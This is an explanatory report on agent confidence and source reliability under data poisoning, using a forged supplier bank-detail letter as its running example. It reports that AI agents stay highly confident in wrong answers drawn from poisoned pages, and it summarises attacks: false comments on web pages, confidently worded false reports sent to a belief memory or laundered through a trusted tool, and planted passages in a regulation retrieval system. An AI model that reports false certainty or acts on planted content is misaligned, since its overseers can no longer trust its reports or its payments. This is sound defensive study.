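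$$\tau\sigma + (1-\tau)\rho$$

If we set $\tau$ to $1-e$ and let $\rho$ be a source that always reports a change, we get the formula for the bank letter. Noor and Yang describe a similar case where a sender with a hidden motive gives the same report whatever the truth is.

They derive the mixture by keeping all but one of the properties that characterize Bayesian updating. The one they drop is that only the ratio between the two probabilities of a report matters. A person who satisfies the remaining properties must update on a mixture of this form. Discounting a doubtful source is therefore compatible with Bayes' rule.

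The property they drop makes a large practical difference. Compare the original source with a quieter one that reports a change 9% of the time when there is one and 0.5% of the time when there isn't. Both have a likelihood ratio of 18, so if the agent trusts them completely, both raise its confidence to 67%. With a 5% chance of tampering, the original source raises confidence to 51% and the quieter one to only 22%. Without tampering, the quieter source would rarely send such a report, so receiving one is evidence of tampering. The agent should then put the chance of tampering at 80%, compared with 28% for the original source.

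Noor and Yang give the example of a text message asking for money. If it comes from a relative, the recipient may worry about the relative, but the same text from an acquaintance looks like a scam. An invoice agent could apply this by tracking how often each supplier writes about its bank details.

Distrust also leads to mistakes when the source is honest. Before opening the letter, the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the supplier has changed banks. If the agent trusted an honest source completely, its confidence would still average 10% after hearing from it, because the occasional large rise would balance the many small falls. An agent that wrongly allows for a 5% chance of tampering averages 7.9%, so it will miss some real changes.

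Noor and Yang show that the error can instead take the form of confirmation bias if the agent imagines that an untrustworthy source answers at random. If the agent thinks there is a 20% chance of this, reports from the same honest source would move its confidence from 10% down to 7.3% on average, or from 90% up to 92.1%, because it discounts reports it didn't expect. Noor and Yang prove that the direction of such a bias depends on how the agent imagines an untrustworthy source behaves, while the degree of distrust affects only the size of the bias.

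Their formula holds the alternative $\rho$ fixed, but they acknowledge that a strategic sender may change tactics as circumstances change. A thief who learns that the agent distrusts letters about bank details might alter the invoice amount instead.

### Judging the claim and the source together

So far the agent has needed a figure for $e$ before reading the letter. For an unfamiliar website, it may have only the site's content to judge by. People in this position often judge the source by the claim, so someone who says the Earth is flat loses credibility. Philosophers have studied whether this is rational, mostly for witnesses and scientific instruments.

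Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, assume that a source is either perfectly reliable or no better than a randomizer. Let $h$ be the prior probability of the claim, $r$ the prior probability that the source is reliable, and $a$ the probability that an unreliable source would make the claim anyway. When the source reports directly on the claim, their model gives

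$$P(\text{claim true} \mid \text{report}) = \frac{h\,(r + a(1-r))}{hr + a(1-r)}, \qquad P(\text{reliable} \mid \text{report}) = \frac{hr}{hr + a(1-r)}$$

A single report thus changes two beliefs at once. Here is what happens when $r$ is 80% and $a$ is 50%:

| Claim | Belief in the claim | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Expected (90% likely beforehand) | Rises to 99% | Rises from 80% to 88% |
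| Surprising (10% likely beforehand) | Rises to 50% | Falls from 80% to 44% |

Trust rises whenever $h$, the probability the agent gives to the claim being true, is greater than $a$, the probability that an unreliable source would make the claim. The agent doesn't have to verify the claim, so a false statement raises trust as much as a true one that the agent finds equally plausible.

An attacker can exploit this by making several ordinary claims first. Suppose the agent gives a new source a 50% chance of being reliable. If the source's first claim is that the supplier has changed banks, the agent's confidence in the change rises from 10% to 25%. If the source first makes three unrelated claims that the agent considers 90% likely, the agent's confidence in the source rises to 85%, and the same claim about the bank then raises its confidence in the change to 58%. A single forged letter with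 the right customer reference and a familiar name at the bottom builds trust in a similar way.

This reasoning wrongly assumes that unreliable sources answer at random. A forger copies the customer reference because it is correct, so $a$ for that detail is close to 100%, and the detail should not raise the agent's trust. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, makes a similar objection to Bovens and Hartmann's model, arguing that it should treat unreliable sources as systematically biased. Before counting a detail in the letter's favour, an agent should therefore ask how likely an attacker would be to include it, and give much more weight to details a forger could not have known than to those printed on every invoice.

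The same disagreement affects the value of independent sources. Bovens and Hartmann found that two matching reports from one instrument can support a hypothesis more than one report from each of two instruments. In their example, the hypothesis starts at 50%, each instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one gives a positive result at random 20% of the time. Two positive results from the same instrument raise confidence to 80%, compared with 77% for two instruments. An unreliable instrument would seldom give two positives in a row, so the repetition is evidence that the instrument works. Claveau shows that the usual preference for varied evidence returns when unreliable sources are biased instead of random. Bias seems the better assumption for a poisoned website, since it will repeat the same claim every time it is read.

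In Bovens and Hartmann's model, if a source may be one that says yes to nearly everything, a second yes from it about a different sign of a hypothesis can lower confidence in that hypothesis. Suppose an agent considers a hypothesis 50% likely and asks one source about two weak signs of it. Each sign appears 40% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 5% if it is false. The source is 50% likely to be reliable and, if it isn't, says yes 90% of the time. The first yes raises the agent's confidence to 58%, but the second lowers it to 54%, because by then the source looks like one that says yes whether or not the sign is there.

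### Sources that are worse than random

Olsson and Angere's model allows a source to be systematically wrong. The agent keeps a probability distribution over every level of reliability, from always right through random to always wrong, rather than a single probability that the source is reliable. If the agent comes to think that a source mostly lies, it treats the source's claims as evidence for the opposite.

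People sometimes reason this way. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, asked volunteers to rate claims from 0 to 10 before and after learning who had made them. One claim was that Valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough, which some participants heard from a nurse and others from a drug addict. Reliable sources raised belief by an average of 1.84 points, and unreliable ones lowered it by 0.72, although a source that answers at random should leave belief unchanged.

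The claims also affected how reliable participants thought the sources were. On the same scale, an expected claim raised a source's rating by 0.45 points, and an unexpected one lowered it by 1.12. When Collins and colleagues repeated this with 79 people recruited online, expected claims had a similar effect (0.51), but the fall after unexpected claims was only 0.2 and could have been due to chance. The evidence that expected claims raise perceived reliability is therefore stronger than the evidence that unexpected ones lower it. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch found support for Bovens and Hartmann's model in a separate experiment, so it remains unclear which model describes human judgement better.

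Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2021), in *Formal models of source reliability*, simulated agents that received ten reports from one source and revised both their belief and their trust in the source after each report. Over a wide range of conditions, these agents were hardly more accurate than an agent that assumed throughout that the source was right about two-thirds of the time.

All of them failed when sources usually lied. An agent that starts out mildly trusting will take a consistent liar's first report as probably true, and each later lie then agrees with what it already believes. Olsson's model can represent a liar, but agents using it rarely identified one in these runs. They did better when they knew in advance how often claims of this kind were true, though errors remained common. When such claims were nearly always true or nearly always false, these agents relied so heavily on their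 expectations that they almost ignored the reports.

Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither model solves the problem of judging an unknown source. They contrast this method with checking a source's past claims against what happened, which doesn't depend on the agent's existing beliefs. The invoice agent, for example, could record whether earlier payments reached the supplier. Such a record helps against sources that are often wrong, but much less against a thief who takes over a supplier's mailbox after years of honest messages.

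*Knowledge through social networks* gives a reason for assuming moderate reliability when a source has no track record: people would hardly bother to communicate if others weren't right more often than wrong. This reasoning is sensible for ordinary conversation but much weaker for a web page written for AI agents.

### Are the estimates good enough to use?

An agent can only guess the figures that all of these formulas need. It can handle uncertainty about $e$ by using the average value. If $e$ is equally likely to be 1% or 20%, the agent should calculate with 10.5%, which gives a confidence of 40%. Rough figures can also be enough to show that an agent is overconfident. No value of $e$ in the earlier table makes the bank letter more than 67% likely to be right, so 95% confidence after reading it is too high whichever value is true. How much confidence justifies a payment depends on what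 an error would cost.

Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the software coordinating AI agents should keep explicit probabilities and update them by Bayes' rule, with the language models only supplying evidence. They acknowledge the opposing view that well-designed prompts and fixed procedures already work, and that there is little evidence that explicit probabilities would improve on them. They reply that prompts suit short, low-stakes tasks, but that in longer tasks uncertainty builds up and sources begin to depend on one another. This is plausible, but the paper offers designs and no experiments.

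Another objection is that nobody knows how likely a particular free-text message would be if a claim were true. Papamarkou and colleagues propose learning this probability from past tasks with known outcomes. That could work for code, where tests soon show whether a program runs. But a company that has never knowingly received a forged bank letter has no such examples to learn from.

### Discounting a source with an exponent

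To allow for unreliable sources, Papamarkou and colleagues raise each source's evidence to a power $\alpha$, which is smaller for sources that deserve less weight. In terms of odds, the update is

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times (\text{likelihood ratio})^{\alpha}$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the letter's ratio of 18 shrinks to about 4.2, and confidence rises to 32% instead of 67%. The exponent also handles repetition, since three copies of one report, each with an $\alpha$ of 1/3, together count exactly as much as a single report.

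The exponent protects less well against tampering than the earlier formula because it sets no ceiling on how far a report can move the agent's confidence. A forged document could be so detailed that an honest version would have a likelihood ratio of a million. An $\alpha$ of 0.5 would reduce that to 1,000, which would still leave the agent 99% confident. With a 5% chance of tampering, the earlier formula would cap confidence at 69%. An exponent suits a noisy or repetitive source better than one that is usually excellent but occasionally forged.

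Papamarkou and colleagues suggest setting the exponents from experience. Each source $i$ accumulates a penalty $L_i$, which grows when the source gave a low probability to what turned out to be true. Its weight is proportional to $e^{-\beta L_i}$, where $e$ is now the mathematical constant and $\beta$ controls how quickly weight falls. As written, the penalty is a total rather than an average, so with $\beta$ at 1 and a penalty of 0.1 per task, a source consulted 20 times would get 27% of the weight and an equally good one consulted 10 times would get 73%. Averaging would fix this, but a supplier's good record would still be weak evidence about whether today's letter is forged.

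### Memory with a limit on trust

Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, built and tested a memory called Nous. Instead of storing plain facts, it stores a probability for each possible value of an item, such as a person's employer. Each new report has a reliability $r$ between 0 and 1. The memory treats $r$ as the chance of seeing that report if it is true, and spreads the remaining $1 - r$ over the alternatives.

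The updating was useful only when reliability varied between reports. On a standard set of questions about long conversations, all reports were equally reliable, and Nous did no better than a memory that kept the latest value. Singh then wrote 60 scenarios with conflicting statements and had a language model estimate each statement's reliability from its wording, so that statements with phrases such as "I think" counted for less. When confident statements tended to be true, Nous found the current value every time, compared with 67% for keeping the latest value and 90% for a language model that read all the statements. Nous was always wrong when the confident statements were false.

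An attacker can easily write confidently. False statements phrased as confirmed and verified received an average reliability of 0.96. Singh therefore limited each report's reliability by its provenance:

$$r = \min(\text{trust in the channel},\ \text{trust based on the wording})$$

Hesitant wording can lower a report's reliability, but confident wording can't raise it above the limit for its channel.

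In a simulation, four trusted reports established a fact, and an attacker then sent up to 50 false ones through a channel with a trust rating of 0.2. None of the attacks changed the stored belief. But ten false reports were always enough to change the belief in a memory that followed the majority, and one was enough in a memory that kept the latest value or relied on wording.

The defence worked for channels rated up to 0.5 and failed above about 0.55. The update rule suggests why. With only two possible values, a report from a channel rated $r$ has a likelihood ratio of $r/(1-r)$, which is 1 when $r$ is 0.5. At 0.55 the ratio is about 1.22, so each false report adds a little evidence for the false value, and the memory counts them all as independent. If the four trusted reports were each rated 0.9, 44 false ones would outweigh them. The 0.5 limit applies to each report separately, whereas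 the $1/e$ ceiling for a shared channel applies to all of its reports together.

Ratings below 0.5 have the opposite problem. At 0.3 the ratio is 0.43, so with two possible values a report lowers the memory's confidence in the reported value, as if the source usually lied. The tampering formula never does this, because its ratio approaches 1 as trust approaches zero. This drop in confidence may partly explain why true corrections fared badly in Singh's tests. When they arrived through a channel rated 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54% on average, and to 21% in the scenarios with the most conflicting reports.

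Singh assigned the channel ratings by hand, and an attacker could get around them by sending false reports through a trusted tool. If the memory gave those reports the tool's high rating, the attack succeeded every time. The success rate returned to zero when the reports kept the low rating of their original source, but Singh did not build the software needed to track a report's source through real tools. In the invoice case, an employee might copy the new account number from the forged letter into the company's supplier list. The memory would then have to give the number the letter's rating instead of the list's.

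## Do agents become less confident when their data is poisoned?

Agents usually become only slightly less confident when someone poisons their data, even though their accuracy falls sharply. They also tend to doubt their correct answers more than their wrong ones. This is far from the ideal update, in which a 5% chance of tampering would limit confidence in the bank letter's claim to about 50%. Attackers cause only some of the overconfidence, since agents that search honest pages are overconfident too.

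### Calibration error and the Brier score

Researchers often measure overconfidence with the expected calibration error. They group answers by stated confidence and find the gap between each group's average confidence and its share of correct answers. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

| Answer | Stated confidence | Right? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | Yes |
| 2 | 90% | Yes |
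| 3 | 90% | No |
| 4 | 60% | Yes |
| 5 | 60% | No |

Two of the three answers given at 90% are right, and so is one of the two given at 60%. The calibration error is

$$\frac{3}{5} \times |0.667 - 0.90| + \frac{2}{5} \times |0.50 - 0.60| = 0.18$$

or 18%. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

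$$\frac{0.1^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.9^2 + 0.4^2 + 0.6^2}{5} = 0.27$$

Zero is the best possible result on both measures. More than half of this Brier score comes from answer 3, the confident mistake.

Three of the five answers are right, so an agent that stated 60% every time would have a calibration error of zero. Its Brier score would be 0.24, only a little better than before, because the Brier score also depends on how well the stated confidences separate right answers from wrong ones. AUROC measures only this separation, and it is 0.58 for the original confidences in this example if ties count as half.

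The calibration error also depends on how researchers group the answers. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) warn in their review, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, that the number and width of the groups can change which method looks best.

### Reading a model's confidence

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a probability along with its answer. Researchers can also take the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer, so that long answers aren't penalized. An answer of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 would score $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.4} = 0.6$.

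This second score changes a great deal with the surrounding prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) calculated token scores for the same answers from five open models in different contexts. The average was 0.15 when the answer followed a bare question and 0.73 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it, which asked for a guess and a probability. A cut-off chosen for one prompt could therefore be useless with another.

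A third method is to ask the same question many times and see how often the answers agree. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, did this 20 times per question and grouped the answers by meaning. If $p_i$ is the share of answers in group $i$, the uncertainty is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

This is zero when all 20 answers agree and 0.69 when they split evenly between two meanings.

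Agreement between an agent's repeated answers can be misleading when the data is poisoned. If an agent reads the same forged letter 20 times, it may well give the thief's account number 20 times. The estimated uncertainty would then be zero, because the method measures how consistently the model interprets the letter, and the letter is clear.

### Search and code have opposite effects

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared how web search and running code affect a model's stated confidence. It tested Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, in three set-ups: answering from memory, using a tool because the prompt told it to, and using a tool after training that rewarded successful tool use. The table gives the model's average confidence on questions it got wrong in all three set-ups.

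| Questions | Tool | From memory | Prompted to use the tool | Trained to use the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 87.9% | 90.1% | 94.8% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 85.9% | 91.1% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | Code | 96.8% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 96.8% | 90.4% | 87.9% |
| MATH-500 | Code | 97.1% | 91.3% | 89.0% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, though it also raised overall accuracy on Natural Questions from 15.5% to 43.1% after training. Code made the model less confident in its wrong answers, but its confidence in them still averaged at least 86%.

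Xuan and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from feedback. A faulty program often produces an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns something, and the model may treat having results as having the answer. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, because the two tools were used on different subjects. The model was also already more confident about mathematics, so its confidence could fall further. If the explanation is right, code should offer little protection when an attacker falsifies its output, as Yang and colleagues did, because a false number doesn't trigger an error message.

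### Rewarding honest confidence

Xuan and colleagues then trained search agents with a reward that depends on both the answer and the stated confidence $q$:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta_1\left(1 - (1-q)^2\right) & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -\beta_2\, q^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

Here $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how much confidence affects the score. If both are 1, a right answer scores 1.99 at 90% confidence and 1 at zero, while a wrong answer scores −0.81 at 90% confidence and 0 at zero. Any right answer therefore scores higher than any wrong one.

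This reward also encourages honesty when $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are equal. Suppose that both are 1 and the agent's chance of being right is $p$. Its expected reward changes with $q$ at the rate

$$2p(1-q) - 2(1-p)q = 2(p - q)$$

which is zero when $q = p$, so the agent does best by stating its true chance of being right.

An older reward gives 1 for a right answer and subtracts the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome. It also favours honest confidence, but an honest agent's expected reward is only $p^2$, compared with $p + p^2$ for the new one. Improving the chance of being right from zero to 10% would earn an agent just 0.01 more under the older reward, compared with 0.11 under the new one. The older reward therefore gives an agent little reason to attempt a hard question when it could give a wrong answer and report zero confidence.

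The results for Qwen2.5-3B on Natural Questions fit this account.

| Training reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 43.1% | 52.8% | 0.600 |
| Older confidence reward | 22.3% | 9.1% | 0.941 |
| New confidence reward | 45.5% | 30.3% | 0.699 |

The older reward produced by far the best calibration, but accuracy fell by almost half. The new reward kept accuracy up and still reduced the calibration error considerably. On factual questions that the model had not trained on, it cut the error from 61.0% to 19.2%. Two other models, with 4 and 7 billion parameters, also became better calibrated. In mathematics with code, the same kind of training reduced the error on AIME 2024 only from 69.2% to 57.3%.

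The search results in this training came from a fixed copy of Wikipedia, and nobody had deliberately falsified them. The agents learned how often an answer based on unpoisoned results is right, and an attacker changes that rate. Xuan and colleagues report that the improvement carried over to live web search, but they did not test poisoned results.

### Plausible wrong answers

Kim and Kang also tested whether models can tell a right answer from a plausible wrong one, taken from another model's mistakes on the same question. They wrote an answer into the prompt as though the model had just given it, and let the model add only the probability that it was correct. On average, models gave the right answer only 5.6 percentage points more confidence than the wrong one. They gave the wrong answer more confidence in 22% of pairs and gave both the same confidence in 46%.

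The models gave answers borrowed from unrelated questions an average confidence of only 18%, so they could recognize an obviously unsuitable answer, much as agents using search rejected the number 11 as the name of a chancellor. The way an answer was spelled affected confidence more than whether it was true. When a question had several accepted forms of the right answer, the models gave the standard form 11.4 points more confidence than the first listed alternative.

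The five models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, gave their probabilities without reasoning first, and had no documents to consult. Many of the questions were too hard for them. A stronger model might be better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Still, an attacker who knows which wrong answers people commonly give would have a good chance of choosing one that such a model rates almost as highly as the truth.

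### Fast decisions on poisoned pages

*Too Fast to Doubt?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how poisoning affects the confidence of four fast decision models. These models can choose what a browser agent clicks next. They return a probability for each option without writing out any reasoning, usually in a fraction of a second. The four were two versions of TypeSafe AI's Jev, plus OpenAI's Luna Decisions and Microsoft Decision-1. TypeSafe trains Jev specifically to give calibrated probabilities.

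Each of the 1,440 artificial tasks showed the model a page with some numbers, a comment from an outsider and two to four buttons. The model had to click the button with the right answer to a calculation. The attacker could change only the comment, using it to give either a false conclusion or false evidence. For example, if a page said that A is 2 and B is 3 and asked whether A is greater than B, the attacker could falsely conclude that A is greater, or claim as evidence that A really stands for −2 and B for −3, which would make A greater if true. Li and colleagues call this prompt injection, but the comments only misstated facts and gave no instructions.

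| Model | Comment | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | Harmless | 94.8% | 93.0% | 2.2% |
| Jev 1.13 | False conclusion | 36.8% | 83.4% | 47.2% |
| Jev 1.13 | False evidence | 36.6% | 76.0% | 41.1% |
| Jev 1.14 | Harmless | 96.5% | 95.4% | 1.7% |
| Jev 1.14 | False conclusion | 80.5% | 86.5% | 6.9% |
| Jev 1.14 | False evidence | 27.2% | 79.9% | 52.8% |
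| Luna Decisions | Harmless | 79.0% | 76.6% | 3.4% |
| Luna Decisions | False conclusion | 33.8% | 79.4% | 45.7% |
| Luna Decisions | False evidence | 45.0% | 54.8% | 11.8% |
| Microsoft Decision-1 | Harmless | 93.6% | 90.4% | 3.3% |
| Microsoft Decision-1 | False conclusion | 43.0% | 89.3% | 46.9% |
| Microsoft Decision-1 | False evidence | 40.4% | 79.0% | 38.6% |

All four models were well calibrated on harmless pages. With poisoned comments, the calibration error ranged from 6.90% to 52.82% across the eight combinations of model and attack, and exceeded 38% in six. Averaged over the four models, false conclusions reduced accuracy from 91% to 49% but confidence only from 89% to 85%. False evidence reduced accuracy to 37% and confidence to 72%. Luna Decisions became more confident when it read false conclusions.

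The two exceptions had different causes. Jev 1.14 mostly rejected false conclusions, so it had fewer errors to be overconfident about. Luna Decisions was wrong more than half the time when it read false evidence, but its confidence fell to 54.8%, only about 10 points above its accuracy.

Task difficulty had opposite effects on the two attacks. As tasks went from easiest to hardest, Jev 1.13's calibration error rose from 23% to 74% with false conclusions but fell from 68% to 20% with false evidence. Li and colleagues argue that a model falls back on the answer it has been given when the calculation is hard, but when the calculation is easy, it calculates correctly from the false figures and reaches the attacker's answer by itself.

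### Why a stricter threshold didn't help

One safeguard is to let the agent act only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. Li and colleagues report results for Jev 1.13 at two thresholds.

| Comment | Decisions at 80% confidence or more | Of these, wrong | Decisions at 95% confidence or more | Of these, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 1,251 | 9 (0.7%) | 1,091 | 2 (0.2%) |
| False conclusion | 924 | 696 (75.3%) | 484 | 464 (95.9%) |
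| False evidence | 700 | 586 (83.7%) | 350 | 317 (90.6%) |

The threshold worked well on harmless pages, but on poisoned ones the stricter setting increased the share of accepted decisions that were wrong. With false conclusions, raising the threshold from 80% to 95% removed 208 of the 228 right decisions but only 232 of the 696 wrong ones.

A confidence threshold helps only if wrong decisions have lower confidence than right ones, and poisoning reversed this. Even when a model resisted a false comment, it usually became less confident. Across the eight combinations, the probability of the right button fell in 87–99% of the tasks that the model had solved on the harmless page. When the model accepted the comment, its choice agreed with what it had just read, and its confidence often stayed high.

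The stricter threshold stopped about half of the wrong decisions caused by false conclusions, but nearly everything the agent would still have done on those pages was wrong.

In ordinary use, most pages would be harmless. Suppose 1% of pages contain a false conclusion and Jev 1.13 behaves as it did in the test. Without a threshold, about 11% of its errors would come from poisoned pages. With a 95% threshold, it would make far fewer errors, but about 70% of them would come from poisoned pages, so an attacker would have chosen most of the remaining errors.

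Telling the models to weigh outside claims cautiously against the records reduced Jev 1.13's calibration error from 47% to 22% for false conclusions but raised it from 41% to 45% for false evidence.

Skipping the reasoning was probably a large part of the problem. Li and colleagues gave 48 of the tasks to GPT-6 Luna, which has the same base model as Luna Decisions but can reason before it answers. With the cautious instruction, GPT-6 Luna was right on 95.8% of poisoned pages, compared with 38.5% for Luna Decisions. It used fewer than 30 tokens of reasoning on average, and took 1.94 seconds instead of 0.29. This comparison measured accuracy, not calibration. Every page also contained the correct figures, so simple arithmetic was enough to detect the false information, which would not be true of a forged bank letter.

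### Confidence in what the documents support

In the master's thesis *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, He (2026) tested an assistant that answers questions about UK building regulations. Most answers are specific figures, such as the minimum width of an escape stair. For 75 of the 150 questions, He added five false passages per question to the document collection, all written in the style of the regulations.

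The assistant rated its confidence in each answer from 1 to 5, and these ratings were converted to a scale from 0% to 100%. It gave the top rating to 95% of its answers when the documents were clean and 75% when they were poisoned. Its average confidence fell from about 98% to 93%. But the share of top-rated answers that were right fell from 91.4% to 61.6%, and the calibration error rose from 10.4% to 30.9%.

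On the 75 questions under attack, only 11.9% of the top-rated answers were right. Under He's strict scoring, an answer is wrong if it leaves out any required figure. The AUROC was 0.188, meaning that a right answer usually had a lower rating than a wrong one. As with the fast decision models, a right answer contradicted some of what the system had read, which may be why it received less confidence.

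The wording of the answers was also a poor warning of errors. In a separate test with a different kind of false document, accuracy fell by 21.6 percentage points, but the share of answers using firm words such as "must" without hedging fell by only 4.3 points. However, 9.4% of right answers mentioned that the sources conflicted, compared with none before.

He also tried a verifier, a second model that checked each sentence of an answer against the passages it cited. When no filter kept out unofficial documents, 115 wrong answers passed this check, and 110 of them cited a planted passage. The verifier's average confidence was 0.74 for the wrong answers that cited planted passages and 0.64 for correct answers. A user who trusted the highest-scoring answers would have done worse than one who picked at random.

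The verifier judged whether the cited text supported the answer. The attacker had written the planted text to support the wrong answer, and it did so strongly. A genuine regulation may support a short answer less directly because it also covers exceptions and related cases. Among passed answers that cited no planted passage, the verifier's AUROC was 0.81, so it was a useful guide when the documents were genuine. In the invoice case, such a verifier would confirm only that the letter contains the new account number.

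Automatic scoring can also hide the damage. He planted fake notices of amendments to three regulations, and all 18 answers gave the false value as the current rule. Many also gave the true value as the older rule, so the scorer marked them correct. A calibration error based on these scores would make the assistant look more reliable than it was.

### How doubt disappears between steps

An agent can be uncertain about a result but pass it to another component without conveying that uncertainty. Shi and colleagues call this "confidence laundering". A search tool needs a query and a payment system needs an account number, so the agent has to choose a single value, and the next component receives only that value.

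They give the example of an agent choosing between three search queries. In one case it gives the first query a probability of 95%, and in another it gives the three queries 36%, 34% and 30%. It sends the first query both times, so the search tool receives identical text. The agent's uncertainty, calculated with the formula given earlier, is about 0.23 in the first case and about 1.10 in the second, which is nearly the maximum for three options.

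The next component can estimate the risk itself, but only from the finished result. Suppose one agent reads the bank letter, considers the change only 51% likely to be genuine, and enters the new number in the supplier list. A second agent that makes payments from the list sees only a valid number in the right field. The neat format may even make the number look as if someone had checked it. Users are in a similar position, because agents that notice conflicts rarely warn them.

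Shi and colleagues argue that components should pass on their uncertainty together with their results. A single score doesn't show whether the problem was an ambiguous request, weak evidence or a conflict between sources, so they propose passing on part of the model's internal activity instead. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that answered questions using web search, a second component identified unstable answers better from this activity than from a score or a written description.

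Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal requires access to the model's internals, that the two components have to be compatible, and that people can't easily read the signal. Poisoned data poses a more basic problem. Their test counted a model as "unstable" when its 20 answers disagreed, so a model that accepts a convincing forgery every time has no instability to pass on. Preserving uncertainty helps only if the first component was uncertain, and in He's experiment it was uncertain mostly about the right answers. Recording that the number came from one unconfirmed letter would be useful even if the first agent had been fully confident in it.

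### What the review recommends

Lin and colleagues argue that a single confidence score at the end of a task is too coarse and comes too late. They recommend estimating, at several points during the task, how likely the whole task is to succeed.

An agent's confidence in each step is not enough to work out the chance that the whole task succeeds. Suppose an agent reads an account number from a letter and later sends a payment to it, and both steps succeed only if the letter is genuine. If half of these letters are genuine, 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated for each step. Multiplying the two gives 25%, but the true chance that both succeed is 50%, because they succeed or fail together. Lin and colleagues also describe the opposite case, in which one step succeeds only when the other fails, so the true chance that both succeed is zero even though the product is still 25%.

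Lin and colleagues recommend calculating the calibration error separately at each step of the task, because combining the steps can hide errors. If an agent always states 50% confidence but succeeds 70% of the time when judged at an early step and 30% at a late one, its combined figures could look perfect. In their experiments with four models on tasks of up to 50 steps, the combined figures hid overconfidence late in the tasks. The agents' stated confidence also did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number.

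The review also recommends identifying where the uncertainty comes from, since different sources need different responses. It says an agent should ask the user when a request is ambiguous, and search or hand the task to someone else when it lacks knowledge. For unreliable tools, the review suggests verification, repeated queries or an outside source. Repeating the query would not help with a poisoned page. When errors have built up over several steps, the review suggests replanning or going back. When agents disagree, it suggests weighing their claims and recording dissent.

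Lin and colleagues judge a confidence estimate by whether it helps the agent decide when to intervene. They compare the expected result of intervening now with the expected result of carrying on. In the invoice case, phoning the supplier before the payment could save the whole amount, while phoning a week later might be too late to recover any of it.

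## What should an agent do when it doubts its data?

An agent that doubts its data should usually look for an easy, independent check before it acts. If there isn't one, the right choice depends on how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it, and how well the agent could manage without the data.

The invoice agent has five options after reading the letter with the new account number. It can pay the new account and warn the user that the number came from one unconfirmed letter. It can check the number with the supplier. It can pay the old account on file. It can ask someone at the company to decide, or it can leave the invoice unpaid.

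A warning is most useful when a person will read the agent's answer before acting on it. It helps much less when the agent is making a payment, because the money leaves the company either way. Asking a colleague helps only if the colleague knows or can find out something the agent can't.

### How sure is sure enough?

Let $p$ be the probability that the new account belongs to the supplier, $G$ what the company gains by paying it if so, and $L$ what it loses if not. Compared with not paying, the average result of paying is

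$$pG - (1-p)L$$

which is positive only when

$$p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

Suppose paying the new account today saves the company €200 in late fees if the change is real, and loses €10,000 if it isn't. The agent should then pay only if its confidence that the change is real is above 10,000/10,200, or about 98%.

If the chance of tampering is 5%, the letter alone justifies only 48% confidence in the account number, and paying on that basis would lose €5,104 on average. Two independent documents reporting a change would raise confidence in the change to about 91%, which is still too low.

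Phoning the supplier on a number the company already had could be enough. Raising confidence from 48% to 98% takes a likelihood ratio of about 54. If the supplier's staff would confirm a genuine new account 95% of the time and a false one 1% of the time, perhaps because a busy clerk says yes without looking, the ratio is 95 and confidence rises to about 99%. A phone number taken from the letter would not be safe to use, since a thief could have printed their own. Even with a number on file, the $1/e$ ceiling means the call can be strong enough only if the chance that a thief controls the line is below about 1.9%.

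The 98% threshold compares paying with not paying, so it doesn't determine whether to call first. If a call takes €10 of staff time and always gives the right answer, it is better than leaving the invoice unpaid whenever $p$ is above 5%, and better than paying immediately whenever $p$ is below 99.9%. An agent that is 99% sure should therefore still call. An imperfect call is worth less. Starting from 48%, a perfect call is worth an average of €86 after its cost, while the call with the busy clerk is worth about €29, because the clerk has a 1% chance of confirming a false account and each such mistake costs €10,000.

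### When the action can be undone

The threshold falls if the company might get its money back, because the expected loss is smaller.

| Chance of recovering a wrong payment | Expected loss | Confidence needed to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | €10,000 | 98% |
| 50% | €5,000 | 96% |
| 90% | €1,000 | 83% |
| 98% | €200 | 50% |
| 99.5% | €50 | 20% |

The threshold falls slowly at first as the chance of recovering the money rises. The agent would need a chance above 98% to justify paying on the letter alone, so even 90% wouldn't be enough. Recovery also depends on somebody noticing the mistake before the thief moves the money, and an agent that has accepted a forgery has no particular reason to check.

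The agent can often take a smaller step instead. It could prepare the payment without sending it, or send €1 to the new account and ask a known contact at the supplier whether it arrived.

These calculations all assume the agent's confidence is calibrated, but poisoning tends to make it miscalibrated. When Jev 1.13 read false conclusions, most of the decisions it made with at least 95% confidence were wrong. For bank details, a company would probably do better with a fixed rule requiring a call for every new account, however confident the agent is.

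### True evidence, bad evidence and none

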